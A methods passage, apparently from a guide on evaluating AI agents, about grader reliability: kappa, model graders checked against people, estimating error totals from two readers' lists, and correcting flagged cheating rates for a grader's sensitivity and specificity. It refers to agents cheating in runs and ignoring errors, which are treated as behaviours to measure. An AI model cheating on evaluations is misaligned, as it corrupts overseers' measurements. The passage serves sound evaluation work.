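Kappa here is (0.800 − 0.454) ÷ (1 − 0.454), or 0.63. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance. With only 35 cases, the 95 percent interval is roughly 0.4 to 0.9.

Readings can be much less reliable even when raw agreement is similar. In the calculator study, a program and a human reader judged whether agents had checked the calculator's results. They agreed on 67 of 81 transcripts, or 83 percent, but kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was only 0.29. The human found checking in 6 transcripts and the program in 16, so they would have agreed 76 percent of the time by chance, mostly by both answering no. The program was right about only 4 of its 16. Most of its errors came from counting any repeated calculation as a check, even when the agent was stuck in a loop.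 Kappa between the two blinded readers was also 0.29, so the question itself was hard to answer from a transcript.

Kappa becomes uninformative when nearly every case falls in one category. On another step in *AMLworld-Compact*, the three readers were unanimous on 27 of 28 transcripts, yet kappa was −0.01, because they had passed almost all of them. Researchers should therefore publish the full table of judgements along with kappa.

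Good agreement can also come from a shared mistake. *A Contradiction Judge Counted Reported Teammate Errors as Hallucinations* (2026) re-examined a study in which a model judge had made the error named in the title. Three new model judges agreed well (kappa 0.76), but the paper treats this only as evidence of consistency because the human labels weren't ready.

For the same reason, checking only the cases on which graders disagree isn't enough. In *When Multi-LLM Agreement Misses Shared Errors* (2026), four automated systems searched company reports for a certain kind of loan condition. A reviewer who read only the disagreements would have skipped about 89 percent of the reports. About 5 percent of the reports in which all four systems found no such condition did contain one, though that estimate relies on two other models, whose work the author partly checked. Reading a random sample of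 the unanimous cases as well would give a reviewer some chance of catching such errors.

### A model as grader

A model can read thousands of transcripts, but the experimenter has to compare its judgements with people's. For *AlphaDiana* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol and two people looked for 17 kinds of error in agents' transcripts. The model agreed with the people on 88 percent of decisions on average, with a kappa of 0.54, about as well as the people agreed with each other. It agreed with one person on 84.5 percent of decisions and with the other on 91.5 percent, so checking it against only one of them could have made it look better or worse.

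Two model graders can give similar verdicts but pick out different details. In *Omokage* (November 2026), an AI reader in Claude Code, usually running Opus 5.5, analysed every session. For the 180 sessions by Claude models, Zhang and colleagues added a second reader, GPT-6.1 Sol in Codex, so that the results wouldn't depend only on one company's model judging that company's products. Both readers received the same transcripts and instructions.

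The two readers agreed most on whether the solution was legitimate, choosing the same label in 98 percent of sessions. They agreed least, in 44 percent of sessions, on whether the agent could have caught the cause of a problem. In most disagreements on that question, the Codex reader answered "unknown" and the other reader gave a definite answer. A rubric should therefore specify when "unknown" is acceptable.

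The readers' lists of errors differed more. The Claude reader listed 3,135 agent errors, and the Codex reader listed 3,683. The researchers matched errors between the two lists if they were at most two steps apart in a transcript, and found 2,213 pairs. That is 71 percent of the Claude reader's list and 60 percent of the Codex reader's.

The overlap between the two readers' lists gives a rough estimate of the total number of errors, by the method ecologists use to estimate an animal population from two catches. If each reader missed errors independently and listed only real ones, there were about 5,200 errors (3,135 × 3,683 ÷ 2,213), compared with about 4,600 on the two lists combined. The true total would be higher if the readers tended to miss the same errors, and lower if some entries were false. Either way, one reader's list is not a reliable count of the errors an agent made.

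When both readers had listed an error, though, they agreed 98 percent of the time on whether the agent had ignored it. They also ranked the six Claude models in the same order by how often each ignored performance problems, with rates from 1.0 to 90.0 percent for one reader and from 1.7 to 92.9 percent for the other. But for Haiku 5.5, one reader's figure was 16 percent and the other's was 10, so a difference of a few points between two agents would mean little if different readers had graded them. No person checked which reader was right when they disagreed.

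### Correcting a rate for the grader's errors

A grader's mistakes don't simply cancel out. Suppose a grader flags 20 percent of runs for cheating. Its sensitivity, the share of cheating runs that it flags, is 90 percent. Its specificity, the share of honest runs that it leaves unflagged, is also 90 percent. The true rate is then:

true rate = (flagged rate + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1) = (0.20 + 0.90 − 1) ÷ (0.90 + 0.90 − 1) = 12.5 percent

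In 1,000 runs, 125 would be cheating, and the grader would flag about 112 of them. It would also flag about 88 of the 875 honest runs, so nearly half of the 200 flags would be false. If the grader had flagged only 10 percent of runs, the estimated cheating rate would be zero, because false alarms alone would produce that many flags.

The correction is only as good as the estimates of the grader's accuracy. If people have checked the grader on 50 honest runs and it judged 45 of them correctly, its specificity could be anywhere from 79 to 96 percent. The true cheating rate could then be between 0 and 18 percent, however many runs the grader has read. With 450 correct out of 500, the range for the cheating rate narrows to between 9 and 15 percent. When a behaviour is rare, it is therefore important that people check many runs in which nothing went wrong.

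METR's adjustment for maintainers is a special case of this formula. Dividing by 68 percent assumes that maintainers accept 68 percent of mergeable patches and never accept an unmergeable one. If they also accepted 10 percent of unmergeable patches, a model with a 34 percent acceptance rate would have an adjusted score of 41 percent instead of 50.

A grader with the same error rates on two agents makes the difference between them look smaller. With 90 percent sensitivity and specificity, a true difference of 10 points appears as 8, and detecting it takes at least 56 percent more runs. Unequal error rates are worse because they can create a difference where none exists. Suppose both agents cheat in 12.5 percent of runs and the grader's sensitivity is still 90 percent, but its specificity is 90 percent for one agent and 85 percent for the other. It will flag 20 percent of the first agent's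 runs and 24 percent of the second's. More runs would make this false difference look more certain, so people need to check the grader separately on each agent's runs.
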